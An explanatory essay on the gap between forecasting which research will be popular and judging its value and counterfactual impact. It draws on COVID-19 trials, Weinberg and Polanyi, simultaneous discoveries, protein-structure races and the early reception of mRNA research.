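# Predicting which research will be popular and judging which research is worth doing

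## What a popularity forecast answers, and what choosing research requires

Research forecasting means predicting how science will develop, including what researchers will study next, which papers they will cite and which experiments will succeed. Scientists and funders have always done some of this by judgement. Computer programs can now do some of it too, because databases record the dates, topics and citation counts of millions of papers, and a program can learn from these records what a topic looks like shortly before it grows. The result is a *popularity forecast*, a prediction of what a field will study, publish or cite.

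Anyone choosing research, whether a student, a funding agency or an AI system that runs its own experiments, needs to know more than how popular it will be. They need to know whether the idea will work when somebody tries it, and guessing that in advance is *outcome prediction*. They also need to know the result's *research value*, which is how much better off science or society would be for having it, whoever finds it. Because others may get the same result anyway, they also need to know the *counterfactual value* of a researcher's work, which is the difference between what happens with that work and what would have happened without it. Research often rates high on one of these measures and low on another. The drug trials of the COVID-19 pandemic illustrate this well because their data are unusually complete.

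### Two COVID-19 drugs

On 20 March 2020 a journal published a non-randomised trial of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 planned, running or finished COVID-19 trials by 9 April, and 110 of them tested hydroxychloroquine alone. The March paper has received 3,224 citations and ranks second in Retraction Watch's *Top 10 most highly cited retracted papers* (2026). It was retracted only in 2024, after it had received all but 56 of those citations. A forecast in March 2020 that hydroxychloroquine would soon become a huge research topic would have been correct.

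Hydroxychloroquine did not work against COVID-19 in RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that 27.0% of the 1,561 patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who received usual care, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Eleven days after announcing that failure, the trial's leaders announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had worked, as *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* recounts. Dexamethasone cut deaths by 18% among patients on oxygen and by 36% among those on ventilators, according to *Potential health and economic impacts of dexamethasone treatment for patients with COVID-19*.

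A drug can be worth testing even if it turns out not to work. Doctors around the world were giving hydroxychloroquine to patients, and a firm negative answer let them stop. The positive answer on dexamethasone was worth much more. The same study of dexamethasone's impact projected that the drug would save about 650,000 lives worldwide in the second half of 2020, with a range from 240,000 to 1.4 million. It noted that the figure could be less than half as large if the drug acted differently where oxygen is scarce.

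Those lives count as RECOVERY's contribution only if the answer would otherwise have come later. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* comes closer to measuring this counterfactual value by looking at a single month. Between mid-June and mid-July 2020, British hospitals admitted about 5,800 COVID-19 patients who could take dexamethasone. If all of them were treated according to the new guidelines, about 1,230 would die, compared with 1,490 without the drug. RECOVERY's contribution within Britain was therefore roughly 260 lives if another trial would have reported the same result in mid-July, and far more if the next trial would have taken until Christmas.

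Other researchers join a topic late. Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials*, found 192 registered randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine or its relative chloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment. In February 2021 Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, concluded that the drug had little or no effect on deaths and that nobody should run further trials. Research teams still registered eight more. By October 2022, 70% of the 192 trials had no public results. This is a clear example of *crowding*, in which many researchers work on the same problem and each one adds less as a result.

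### How a program forecasts popularity

Popularity forecasts typically start by mapping how research concepts are connected in the literature. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) represented each concept as a point and drew a line between two concepts if a paper had combined them. They then trained a neural network to predict which unconnected pairs would soon gather at least a set number of citations. The pairs it ranked highest later received over a thousand times as many citations as the average pair.

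A newer system uses language models. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word; with further training it can follow instructions, answer questions or give scores. *Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used one to extract concepts from papers at three computing conferences, and others to rate pairs of concepts on qualities such as current relevance and how long attention to them was likely to last. The task was to predict, from the map as it stood at the end of 2023, which unlinked pairs would appear together in papers of 2024 and 2025 and collect five or more citations. Roughly the top 15% of new pairs meet that threshold.

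The system's macro F1 scores on the three conferences were between 0.68 and 0.75. Macro F1 is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and guessing by coin flip on this balanced test gives about 0.5. When the training examples came from earlier years, which is closer to real forecasting, the scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.64. The system still did better than chance and every alternative Yoon and colleagues tried, but it is far from reliable.

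More importantly, the test counts overlooked pairs as wrong answers. Researchers did combine 36% of the pairs used as negative examples, but the work got little notice. No paper in the collection combined the rest. A brilliant idea that everyone overlooked in 2024 therefore has the same label in the training data as a foolish one. Learning from these labels is appropriate for a program that forecasts popularity, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the forecast to decide which research is worth doing.

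### What citations record

Citations are a proxy for research quality, which nobody can observe directly. *Citation models and research evaluation* (2022) calls this the fundamental problem of research evaluation. It means that citations can only be checked against other proxies.

Authors cite papers for different reasons, but a citation count adds all their citations together. *Citation Statistics* (2009) discusses a distinction that the sociologist Susan Cozzens made in the 1980s between "reward" citations, which acknowledge an intellectual debt, and "rhetorical" ones, which serve the citing author's argument. The count includes both kinds, as well as citations that criticize the cited work. For example, a paper reporting that hydroxychloroquine had failed, and citing the March 2020 trial as the source of the idea, raised that trial's total by one.

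Academics who try to define research quality tend to settle on rigour, originality and significance, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) describes citations as best at reflecting a paper's influence on other science, and likely to undervalue work whose strength lies in its rigour, its novelty or its effect on society. Expert reviewers' scores are also an imperfect measure of quality, and they overlap only weakly with citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), which compared the two for papers accepted at machine-learning conferences, gives as one likely reason that papers in more popular subfields gather citations whatever their quality.

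CausalCite, a measure in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), is an attempt to use citations to answer the counterfactual question of what would have happened if a paper had never existed. It compares the citations of papers that built on that paper with those of papers on similar topics that did not. This removes some of the effect of a topic's general popularity, which is an improvement. But it still measures a difference in citations, so a paper that led to a hundred pointless follow-ups could score well.

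### Research taste

Researchers call the ability to choose well *research taste*. It is the judgement they use to pick problems, approaches and next experiments when no rule settles the choice. This definition follows Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In *Two rules for good research taste*, agarriga uses the term more narrowly, mostly to mean a set of heuristics for telling which problems are worth tackling and which papers are worth reading. The essay is largely a complaint about mathematically attractive methods that researchers keep taking up even though they don't produce results.

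Nanda's broader version usefully separates choosing a problem from choosing the next step. A researcher may know by the evening whether an experiment on an odd result was a good idea, but may have to wait three years to find out whether a three-year project was, and will choose only a handful of such projects in a career. Nanda says taste comes mainly from practice and feedback, so people should become good at choosing next steps well before they become good at choosing problems. The same ought to hold for a machine that learns from examples, since it will have far more examples of next steps than of problem choices.

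A well-chosen next step can also change which problem a team works on. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda, had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that tries to break a network's internal activity into separate, understandable concepts. To check whether the tool could do anything useful yet, they tested it on spotting harmful requests to a chatbot. A much simpler method beat it, even on kinds of request that neither had seen in training. This result and similar negative ones elsewhere, including those in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), led the team to move on to other problems, away from what their colleagues were doing. They speculated that the field had put too much effort into the tool, though they did not call it useless.

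### Weinberg and Polanyi

People were arguing about who should choose research, and by what standard, long before the software existed. US government spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, Weinberg (1963) argued that this growth could not continue and that someone would eventually have to choose between whole fields. Alvin Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the largest US government research centres, and had more experience than most people in making such choices.

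Weinberg divided the criteria for choosing research into internal and external ones. The internal criteria are whether a field is ripe for progress and whether its researchers are good, which only the field's own experts can judge. The external criteria concern why anyone should pursue the field at all, and here Weinberg listed technological merit, social merit and scientific merit. Scientific merit means how much the field contributes to the sciences around it. Specialists are badly placed to judge their own field by these external criteria. A panel of oceanographers will find that oceanography deserves more money, and in such a panel "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same." Weinberg saw a similar weakness in the scientific literature, where authors and referees share assumptions that neither thinks to question. The same objection applies to any program that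 learns its standards from a field's citations or journal decisions.

Weinberg then graded real fields, which most writers on the subject avoid doing. Molecular biology got an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics did well on the internal criteria and poorly on the external ones. Weinberg was most bothered that it occupied brilliant people who could have contributed more elsewhere, which is effectively a counterfactual argument. Nuclear energy, Weinberg's own field, scored very well, and Weinberg openly admitted bias. In Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two Open Letters*, the physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted the three external criteria, but not everything in the article.

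External criteria are difficult to apply because nobody can see far enough ahead, as Weinberg knew. Hardly anyone could have guessed at the start that nuclear magnetic resonance, which began as physics, would become an essential tool of chemistry. Weinberg therefore restricted the criteria to expensive science. He argued that small projects could score zero on every external criterion and still deserve support if good people were doing them.

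The best case for leaving the choice to researchers had appeared a year earlier. In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist turned philosopher, asks the reader to imagine a team assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. The team does best when everyone watches the puzzle and places a piece wherever they spot an opening, because they can all see what each new piece makes possible. Splitting up the pieces and working alone would fail, since few of any one person's pieces fit together, and a supervisor directing every move would limit the team to what one person can see. Scientists follow the first method by reading each other's results. Polanyi called this mutual adjustment and compared it to a market, with published findings in the role of prices.

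Polanyi also gave two examples as evidence. In 1945 a government committee worried that universities were following fashion, and asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, for lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the chemistry list and thought it vague and trivial. The exercise ended after a year with seven recommendations, which the universities seem to have ignored. In the second example, a radio programme asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell in January 1945, months before the atomic bomb exploded, what practical use relativity might have, and neither could think of one.

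Polanyi's conclusion that outsiders can only "kill or mutilate" science, never steer it, is too strong, because one failed committee does not prove that every attempt must fail. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes the warnings seriously but favors more moderate conclusions. Polanyi also conceded that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but accepted this as necessary to keep out cranks.

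Still, Polanyi's argument does not support following the crowd. The jigsaw works because helpers go where they can add a piece. If twenty of them reach for the same corner, mutual adjustment has broken down. When too many farmers grow wheat, its price falls and some of them switch, but when too many researchers enter a topic, citations to it tend to go up because there are more people to cite it. A popularity forecast therefore lacks the signal that keeps Polanyi's system balanced. COVID-19 trials became crowded in this way, even though public registries let everyone see which trials were under way. By April 2020, treatments already under test in eleven trials of more than 5,000 people each were also under test in 169 smaller ones.

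### What one more researcher adds

A simple model shows how far apart value and counterfactual value can get. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose other researchers finish a project at a rate of λ (lambda) a year. A rate of 2 means an average wait of six months; a rate of 0.1 means ten years. A newcomer would add a rate of μ (mu). Once anyone finishes, the result is worth v a year from then on, and the discount rate r makes later benefits count for less. The newcomer's counterfactual value is

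vμ / ((λ + r)(λ + μ + r))

The formula multiplies a prize by the chance of winning it. If the newcomer finishes first, the world gains v a year until the others would have finished anyway. The others finish at rate λ and future gains are discounted at rate r, so the prize is worth v / (λ + r) on average when the newcomer finishes. The newcomer finishes at rate μ, so the probability of coming first, discounted for the wait, is μ / (λ + μ + r).

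We can compare a popular project with a neglected one for a newcomer who would need about two years on either (μ = 0.5), using a discount rate of 5%.

| | Popular project | Neglected project |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the result per year (v) | 10 | 2 |
| Rate at which others finish (λ) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Prize for finishing first | 4.9 | 13.3 |
| Discounted chance of finishing first | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Newcomer's counterfactual value | 0.96 | 10.3 |

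The popular result is five times as valuable, but the newcomer does more than ten times as much good by working on the neglected one, because others will produce the popular result anyway.

The neglected project may be neglected because it is hard, and a newcomer who expects to finish it in two years may be too optimistic. Lowering μ for that project alone accounts for this in the model. The project loses its lead once μ falls below about 0.012, which corresponds to an average of about 86 years of work. That is a comfortable margin for a newcomer with a specific reason to expect progress.

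It is less reassuring for someone who has no such reason, because λ is a total and does not show how many people contribute to it. If one team produces the whole rate of 0.1, a newcomer of equal ability adds another 0.1, and the neglected project is clearly the better choice, with a counterfactual value of 5.3. If twenty teams contribute 0.005 each, an equally able newcomer adds only 0.005, which is worth 0.43, and the popular project is the better choice. A hard problem can look neglected because it lacks results. Anyone claiming an advantage on a neglected problem should be able to say why they would do better than the people who have already tried.

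The opposite error is to assume that a question will be answered soon because many people are working on it. In April 2020 hydroxychloroquine was one of the most crowded subjects in medicine, yet half of all COVID-19 trials planned to recruit 120 people or fewer, too few to settle whether a drug prevents deaths. Others were therefore likely to produce a decisive answer much more slowly than the number of trials suggests, and a large trial like RECOVERY could add a lot by testing the popular drug properly. How soon and how well others will finish matters more than how many are working. Simultaneous discoveries and races to solve the same protein structure give some idea of how often others do finish.

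The model assigns no value to finishing second, although a second trial can confirm the first or show that it was wrong. It also ignores partial results and treats v as known, although Weinberg and Polanyi were arguing mostly about how to estimate it. The most serious omission may be how other researchers react to the newcomer's choice. Suppose the newcomer joins the popular project and pushes an equally able colleague into the neglected one. The neglected project then gains as much as if the newcomer had joined it, so joining the popular project is worth 10.3 after all. If the displaced colleague leaves research instead, the popular project has only swapped one worker for another, and the newcomer has added nothing to either project. Which of these happens depends on jobs and funding in the field, and citation records don't contain that information.

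## Discoveries others would have made: simultaneous findings and protein-structure races

How much a researcher adds depends on how soon somebody else would have got the same result. Nobody can rerun history to find out, but in many cases two people made the same discovery separately. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. Charles Darwin had not yet published his theory of natural selection when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing much the same theory.

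### What simultaneous discoveries show

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) compiled the classic list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention tends to appear once a culture has the ingredients for it, and that individual genius matters less than people suppose. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) examined 264 multiple discoveries in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. Two people had made 179 of them, three had made 51, four had made 17, and five or more had made the remaining 17. Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Often, he thought, a second person had been working toward the same discovery but stopped after seeing the first paper.

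Merton was right that lists of this kind leave out people who stopped. But they also leave out every discovery that only one person was ever going to make, so we can't use them to estimate what share of discoveries is replaceable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) how easily chance could produce Merton's numbers. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, about 368 apples will have no hands on them, 368 will have one, 184 will have two, 61 will have three and 15 will have four. The last three counts are close to Merton's.

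In this orchard, someone who gets hold of an apple has a 37% chance of being the only one holding it. Merton's figures are therefore consistent with more than a third of a scientist's discoveries going unmade without that scientist, at least for a while. The fit is poor for discoveries made by five or more people. Chance gives about four apples held by that many, while Merton had 17 such discoveries. Some discoveries were evidently much riper than others, so an average is a poor guide to any particular one.

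### Discoveries nobody else was near

Wentworth (2024), in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, advises people who want to know where science was heading anyway to study discoveries that several people made independently. For those who want their own work to make a difference, he recommends studying "singular" discoveries, which nobody else was close to making. His related essay, *Leading The Parade*, compares some successful researchers to the person who walks in front of a marching band. If that person wandered off, the band would hesitate for a moment and then carry on along the route.

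Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, is often cited as a singular discovery. By contrast, the inventors of the transistor, which came out of the same laboratory at about the same time, worried that a university group, perhaps the one at Purdue, would beat them to it. Historians have no similar evidence of rivals close behind Shannon, possibly because few people had noticed a general problem to solve.

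When news travels fast, a lack of known rivals is weak evidence that nobody else was close to a discovery. Someone six months behind Shannon would have had nothing left to publish, and the speed with which engineers took up his theory may mean that the field was ripe for it. Proving that nobody was close requires a long period in which the discovery went unused. Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance went unused for decades before several other scientists rediscovered it. Mendel was far ahead of everyone, yet he seems to have made little difference to when genetics began. This is the strongest objection to Wentworth's advice, because the discoveries that are easiest to prove singular often had little effect at the time.

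Counting rivals can also mislead, because some of them may have relied on the discoverer's work. Einstein later said that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, and the work of Lorentz and Poincaré supports this. But the two people who came closest to general relativity, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, arguably did so because they were following Einstein's unfinished work. Counting Hilbert as an independent discoverer would make Einstein look more replaceable than he was.

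Even when two people make a discovery independently, that does not settle whether others would have made it without them. A reply to *Leading the Parade* argues that it matters how many people could have made the discovery, and guesses that no more than about five people of Newton's time could have invented calculus. Losing one person out of five is a much bigger loss than losing one out of five thousand.

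Making a discovery a year before a rival would have can also be worth more than it seems, because it can bring later discoveries forward too. Suppose important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, one a year, and each is worth $1 billion a year from then on. If someone makes next year's discovery this year, all the later ones also come a year earlier, so the world is $1 billion a year better off for as long as the sequence lasts. Real science has many parallel sequences, and other bottlenecks would often cancel the head start.

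Wentworth's advice is a sensible corrective for anyone who has learned the history of science from lists of simultaneous discoveries. But as a guide to strategy, it is based only on people who worked alone and turned out to be right. It omits those whose solitary work led nowhere, and there may have been a great many of them. Better evidence would come from a field where the losers also leave records.

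### Races to solve the same protein

Structural biology is such a field. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a protein crystal, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, because journals require it. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper is published, typically two to six months later, or until a year has passed without one. It therefore holds finished structures from teams whose competitors published first, including structures those teams never published.

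Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the upload and release dates to find races. They counted a race whenever at least two teams had uploaded structures of the same protein, or a very similar one, before any of those structures was released, so that no team could see another's upload. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or 5% of the total.

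One race was to determine the structure of an enzyme called P450cam joined to the protein that supplies it with electrons. A team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure to the archive on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden team, and the archive released it two months before Leiden's. *Science* published the Irvine paper, which received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden paper appeared in a more specialised journal and received 39. The Leiden team described the Irvine team's arrangement of the two proteins as essentially identical to its own. Without the Irvine team, the structure would have become public about two months later.

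### Why important proteins get worse work

In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked how the threat of such races affects the work itself. They began with a model of two scientists who have the same idea but can't see each other's progress. Each first decides how much to invest in getting started, which in this field largely means trying to grow a usable crystal. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to work before publishing. Working longer improves the result, with diminishing returns, but gives the rival more time to publish first.

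The scientist chooses the working time m that maximises

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

P is the project's potential, and Q(m) is the share of that potential the scientist achieves in m years of work. The term in square brackets is the expected credit. The scientist finishes first with probability π and earns θ₁ times the project's value, or finishes second and earns a smaller multiple, θ₂. The first term discounts rewards that arrive later.

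P multiplies everything else in the expression, so by itself it has no effect on the best choice of m. A scientist without rivals would take as much care over a famous protein as over an obscure one. But a higher P makes it worthwhile for both scientists to invest more in getting started, so each is more likely to face a rival, and both respond by publishing sooner. In the model, scientists therefore do their poorest work on the most important projects.

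To test this, Hill and Stein needed to know how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They measured this "potential" with predicted citations. A statistical procedure selected from more than 4,000 characteristics that researchers could see in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism and gene it came from, and the number of papers already written about it. It used the selected characteristics to predict where the eventual paper would rank by citations in its first three years. The predictions explained about 18% of the variation in the papers' rank. Hill and Stein used this forecast of popularity to find out which proteins attracted the most scientists.

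They applied it to about 20,000 newly solved structures. The main comparison is between proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential, among structures from ordinary university and company labs:

| | High-potential compared with low-potential proteins |
|---|---|
| Chance of a late-stage race | 3.8 percentage points higher, from a base of about 6% |
| Time from X-ray data to upload | about 2.5 months shorter, from a base of about 1.8 years |
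| Quality of the structure | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

The quality score combines how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the researchers set aside, and how many of the model's bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or validates these measures itself, so authors cannot inflate them. The evidence on speed is weaker because the archive does not record when researchers began growing crystals, a step that can take longer than everything else.

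The differences in quality matter for drug design, which requires fairly precise structures. By one common rule of thumb, about 35% of the new structures from ordinary labs lacked the necessary resolution. Proteins with better structures are also the targets of more drugs.

The drop in quality could also arise because important proteins are harder to solve. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, a good predictor of quality, the effect shrank by only about a tenth. Their best check uses structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to race. These are large, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide variety of proteins, and they publish papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other labs. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these groups should show the same drop in quality as everyone else.

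Quality also fell with potential in the structural-genomics groups, but much less steeply. The difference between the two slopes implies that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and speeds them up by over four months. The remaining 0.3 or so of the decline in quality could come from difficulty, or from the structural-genomics groups caring a little about priority. Hill and Stein treat 0.4 as a cautious estimate. These groups tend to work on smaller and less studied proteins, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the two sets of proteins overlap a good deal.

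A survey experiment also supports this explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told it was headed for a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for those told it was headed for a middling one. In a second question, biologists who were fairly sure they had a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who were fairly sure they had none. The effect on planned quality checks was small, at 3.4%. In a survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences, people in every field said they would hurry if they had a rival. But they were less likely than structural biologists to expect an important project to attract one, so quality probably drops less on important work in other fields.

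### The bill for rushed structures

When Hill and Stein replaced each first structure with the best version anyone later uploaded, the loss of quality from racing shrank by about three-quarters. But improving a protein structure usually means starting again with a new crystal, and the best version comes an average of 4.1 years after the first.

Hill and Stein estimated the cost of this duplication by multiplying the number of repeat structures by the cost of solving one, which they put at $120,000. Their strictest count, which includes only repeats that clearly improved on the original, gives 18,963 structures and $2.3 billion. Counting every repeat gives 54,816 structures and $6.6 billion. If the cost per structure ranges from $80,000 to $160,000, the total since the archive opened in 1971 is between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

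The upper end is hard to believe as a cost of racing. Scientists solve a protein again for many reasons, such as to see it attached to a different molecule, and better equipment would have prompted some of the repeats however careful the first team had been. The strict count is more plausible, though it too assumes that a patient first team would have made the repeat unnecessary. However, none of these figures includes the harm from waiting several years for a structure good enough to use.

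### What it costs to be second

Hill and Stein found that teams that lose scientific races still receive substantial credit, although economists have often modelled such races as winner-take-all. Teams that lost after uploading their protein structures were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish, from a base of 88%. They were about 20% less likely to reach a top-ten journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations over five years, which is a citation split of 56% to 44% between winner and loser.

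The penalty comes mostly from which journal publishes each paper. Among races in which both papers appeared in ranked journals, the citation gap was 16%, and it fell to 4% after adjusting for the journal. Reputation also affects citations. A team with a strong record collected 65% of the pair's combined citations when it beat a team with a weak one, while the weaker team collected only 46% when it won. The measured quality of the structures hardly differed. Each pair of papers reported nearly the same result, so the gaps in their citation counts can have little to do with research value.

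Biologists expect scooping to be much more common and damaging than it is. In a survey, they put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27% on average, while the rate in the archive was about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner. The published study reports 822 responses, but Kellogg Insight's article about the research, *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), gives 877.

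The gap between 27% and 3% somewhat overstates the respondents' error. They were asked about a very promising project that lost to a paper in *Science*, and in the most comparable part of the archive the rate was 8%. They may also have been counting papers that overlapped with theirs but solved a different protein. Still, 27% is about three times the 8% rate, and people who fear a race will rush even when they have no competitors.

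### Why a low scoop rate doesn't make anyone irreplaceable

The 3% covers only the few months between upload and release, so it leaves out rivals who would have finished a year later. It therefore doesn't show that the other 97% of projects would never have happened without the teams that did them.

Hill and Stein also looked for teams that had collected X-ray data but not yet uploaded a structure when somebody else released one. They studied 1,778 of these earlier scoops, along with 979 late ones that had the necessary dates. The data don't show teams that were still growing crystals when they were scooped, teams that dropped the project before uploading anything, or teams that would have taken up the protein later had it still been unsolved.

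The share of proteins that a second team would have solved depends heavily on how much time is allowed. Among newly solved proteins from ordinary labs, 7.7% involved a late-stage race, meaning a second team finished within roughly four months of the first. As a rough calculation, if rivals kept finishing at that rate, λ in the formula for counterfactual value would be about 0.24 a year. The average wait for another team would then be about four years, and around 70% of the proteins would have a second solution within five years.

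These numbers are only illustrative. Some proteins attract many teams and others none, which makes 70% too high for a typical mixture, though improving methods would raise the figure. But the example shows that a scoop rate below 10% is compatible with other teams doing most of the work before long.

The archive holds an average of six uploads for each group of similar proteins. These repeats are weaker evidence than they seem that other teams would have made the first discovery themselves, because a first structure makes later ones easier to produce, sometimes much easier. Crystallographers can use it as a template for interpreting their own X-ray data, and teams that lost a race before uploading their structure used a template more often than teams that lost after uploading.

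Finishing first also had counterfactual value because it freed some of the rival's effort for new questions, a benefit that a simple count of months saved doesn't include. Teams that lost early and carried on took 1.4 years longer than those that lost late, and they added more structures to their papers and were more likely to write about what the protein does. Teams that gave up altogether may have gained or lost more, but they left no upload to study.

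### Why too many people choose the same problem

Philosophers of science have asked whether researchers divide their effort sensibly among problems. Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, pointed out that scientists who seek only truth and share the same evidence could all choose the most promising method and neglect the others. Scientists who want credit spread out more, because each has a smaller chance of earning it with a crowded method. Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended giving credit to whoever is first on similar grounds. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so rewarding it would draw effort to where it adds little.

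The desire for credit spreads researchers across problems, but usually not enough. As an invented example, suppose solving a popular problem is worth 100, each team that tries has an independent 50% chance of solving it, and every team has the same expected share of the credit. There are also plenty of neglected problems, each worth 20 on average to a team that works on it alone.

| Teams on the popular problem | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected credit per team | Value added by the last team to join |
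|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 29.2 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 23.4 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 19.4 | 3.1 |

Society benefits most when two teams work on the popular problem, because a third would add only 12.5 there but 20 elsewhere. However, the third team expects 29.2 in credit if it joins and the fourth expects 23.4, so both join and only the fifth stays away. Most of the credit the third and fourth teams collect would otherwise have gone to the first two.

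In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani model a version of this argument in which researchers move from problem to problem over time. Competition sends too many of them to the problems with the highest returns. Those problems get solved too soon, while work goes undone on other problems where the extra researchers would have been more useful.

The protein data suggest that competition for credit may spread scientists across problems even less than the table implies. In the table, a new team takes part of its credit from the others. In the protein archive, a losing paper still receives 79% as many citations as the winner. Some of those citations may have gone to the winner if it had no rival, but nobody knows how many. If most of them are additional, a scientist who counts citations has little reason to avoid a crowded problem. Some journals, including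 *PLoS Biology*, now promise to consider scooped papers, which should reduce rushing. In Hill and Stein's model, more credit for finishing second would also make entering a race more attractive.

The structural-genomics groups can avoid the problem because their funders pay them to cover the neglected proteins. Their published papers get fewer citations than those of other labs, and most of their structures never appear in a paper. A popularity forecast would rank much of this work near the bottom, yet its wide coverage has made it easier for everyone to solve related proteins.

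### When a race is worth running

Speed can justify a crowded race if people urgently need the answer. A two-month delay in solving the P450cam structure probably did little harm, but the same delay in solving the structure of the coronavirus spike protein in early 2020 could have held up vaccines.

Racing also makes sense while nobody knows who will succeed. Growing a protein crystal involves a lot of luck, so several teams are more likely than one to produce a crystal. Once a team has a good crystal, solving the structure is much more predictable, and in Hill and Stein's model a second team adds nothing at that stage. Crystallographers used to have an informal custom that when a team announced it had crystals, others would leave it to finish the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

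Hurried work does less harm when others can easily build on it. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If Sibley had feared a rival and stopped at 350, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any of the work. Others can't improve a poor crystal structure by adding to it in this way, which is why rushing does so much harm in structural biology.

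Finally, a second team can check the first. The Leiden team's result supported the Irvine structure, and because neither group had seen the other's work, their agreement was stronger evidence than a later repeat would have been. Such checks are most useful where results are often wrong, and less useful where an archive can automatically test each result against the data, as with protein structures.

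## Messenger RNA and other work the field was slow to recognise

A field can overlook a useful result for years, and during that time an accurate forecast of citations may rank the work far below its value. The best-known recent example is the messenger RNA research behind two of the COVID-19 vaccines, although its history is more complicated than the popular account.

### What Karikó and Weissman found

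Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. In the 1980s biologists learned to make it efficiently without growing cells, which suggested a new kind of medicine in which doctors could inject mRNA and the patient's own cells would make the protein. But synthetic mRNA seemed unstable, was hard to deliver into cells and caused inflammation, according to the Nobel Assembly's (2023) announcement of that year's medicine prize.

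Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), worked on the inflammation that RNA can cause. Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues (2005), in *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors*, exposed human dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to infections, to RNA from various sources. Bacterial RNA provoked a strong response, while most mammalian RNA provoked little. Mammalian RNA contains many more chemically modified building blocks, so the team made RNA with a modified version of one of the four usual blocks. This greatly reduced the inflammatory response and sometimes abolished it. In dendritic cells taken straight from blood, only modifying the block uridine worked. In laboratory-grown dendritic cells, 14 to 29 modified blocks in a strand of 1,571 were enough to halve the release of one inflammatory signal.

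The paper presents this mainly as a discovery about how the immune system distinguishes bacterial RNA from the body's own. Karikó and colleagues mentioned the design of therapeutic RNAs only at the very end, so a reviewer had to work out the most valuable application largely unaided. In 2008 and 2010 Karikó and Weissman showed that cells also make much more protein from modified mRNA.

### How funders and journals received it

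Karikó began trying to interest funders in mRNA in the early 1990s, when many colleagues were more excited about gene therapy, which used the more stable DNA. Penn demoted her in 1995, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty quality’* (2023) describes a department that judged its researchers by "dollars per net square footage" of lab space. She left for the German company BioNTech in 2013. Penn has since earned more than $1 billion in royalties from patents on her discoveries with Drew Weissman.

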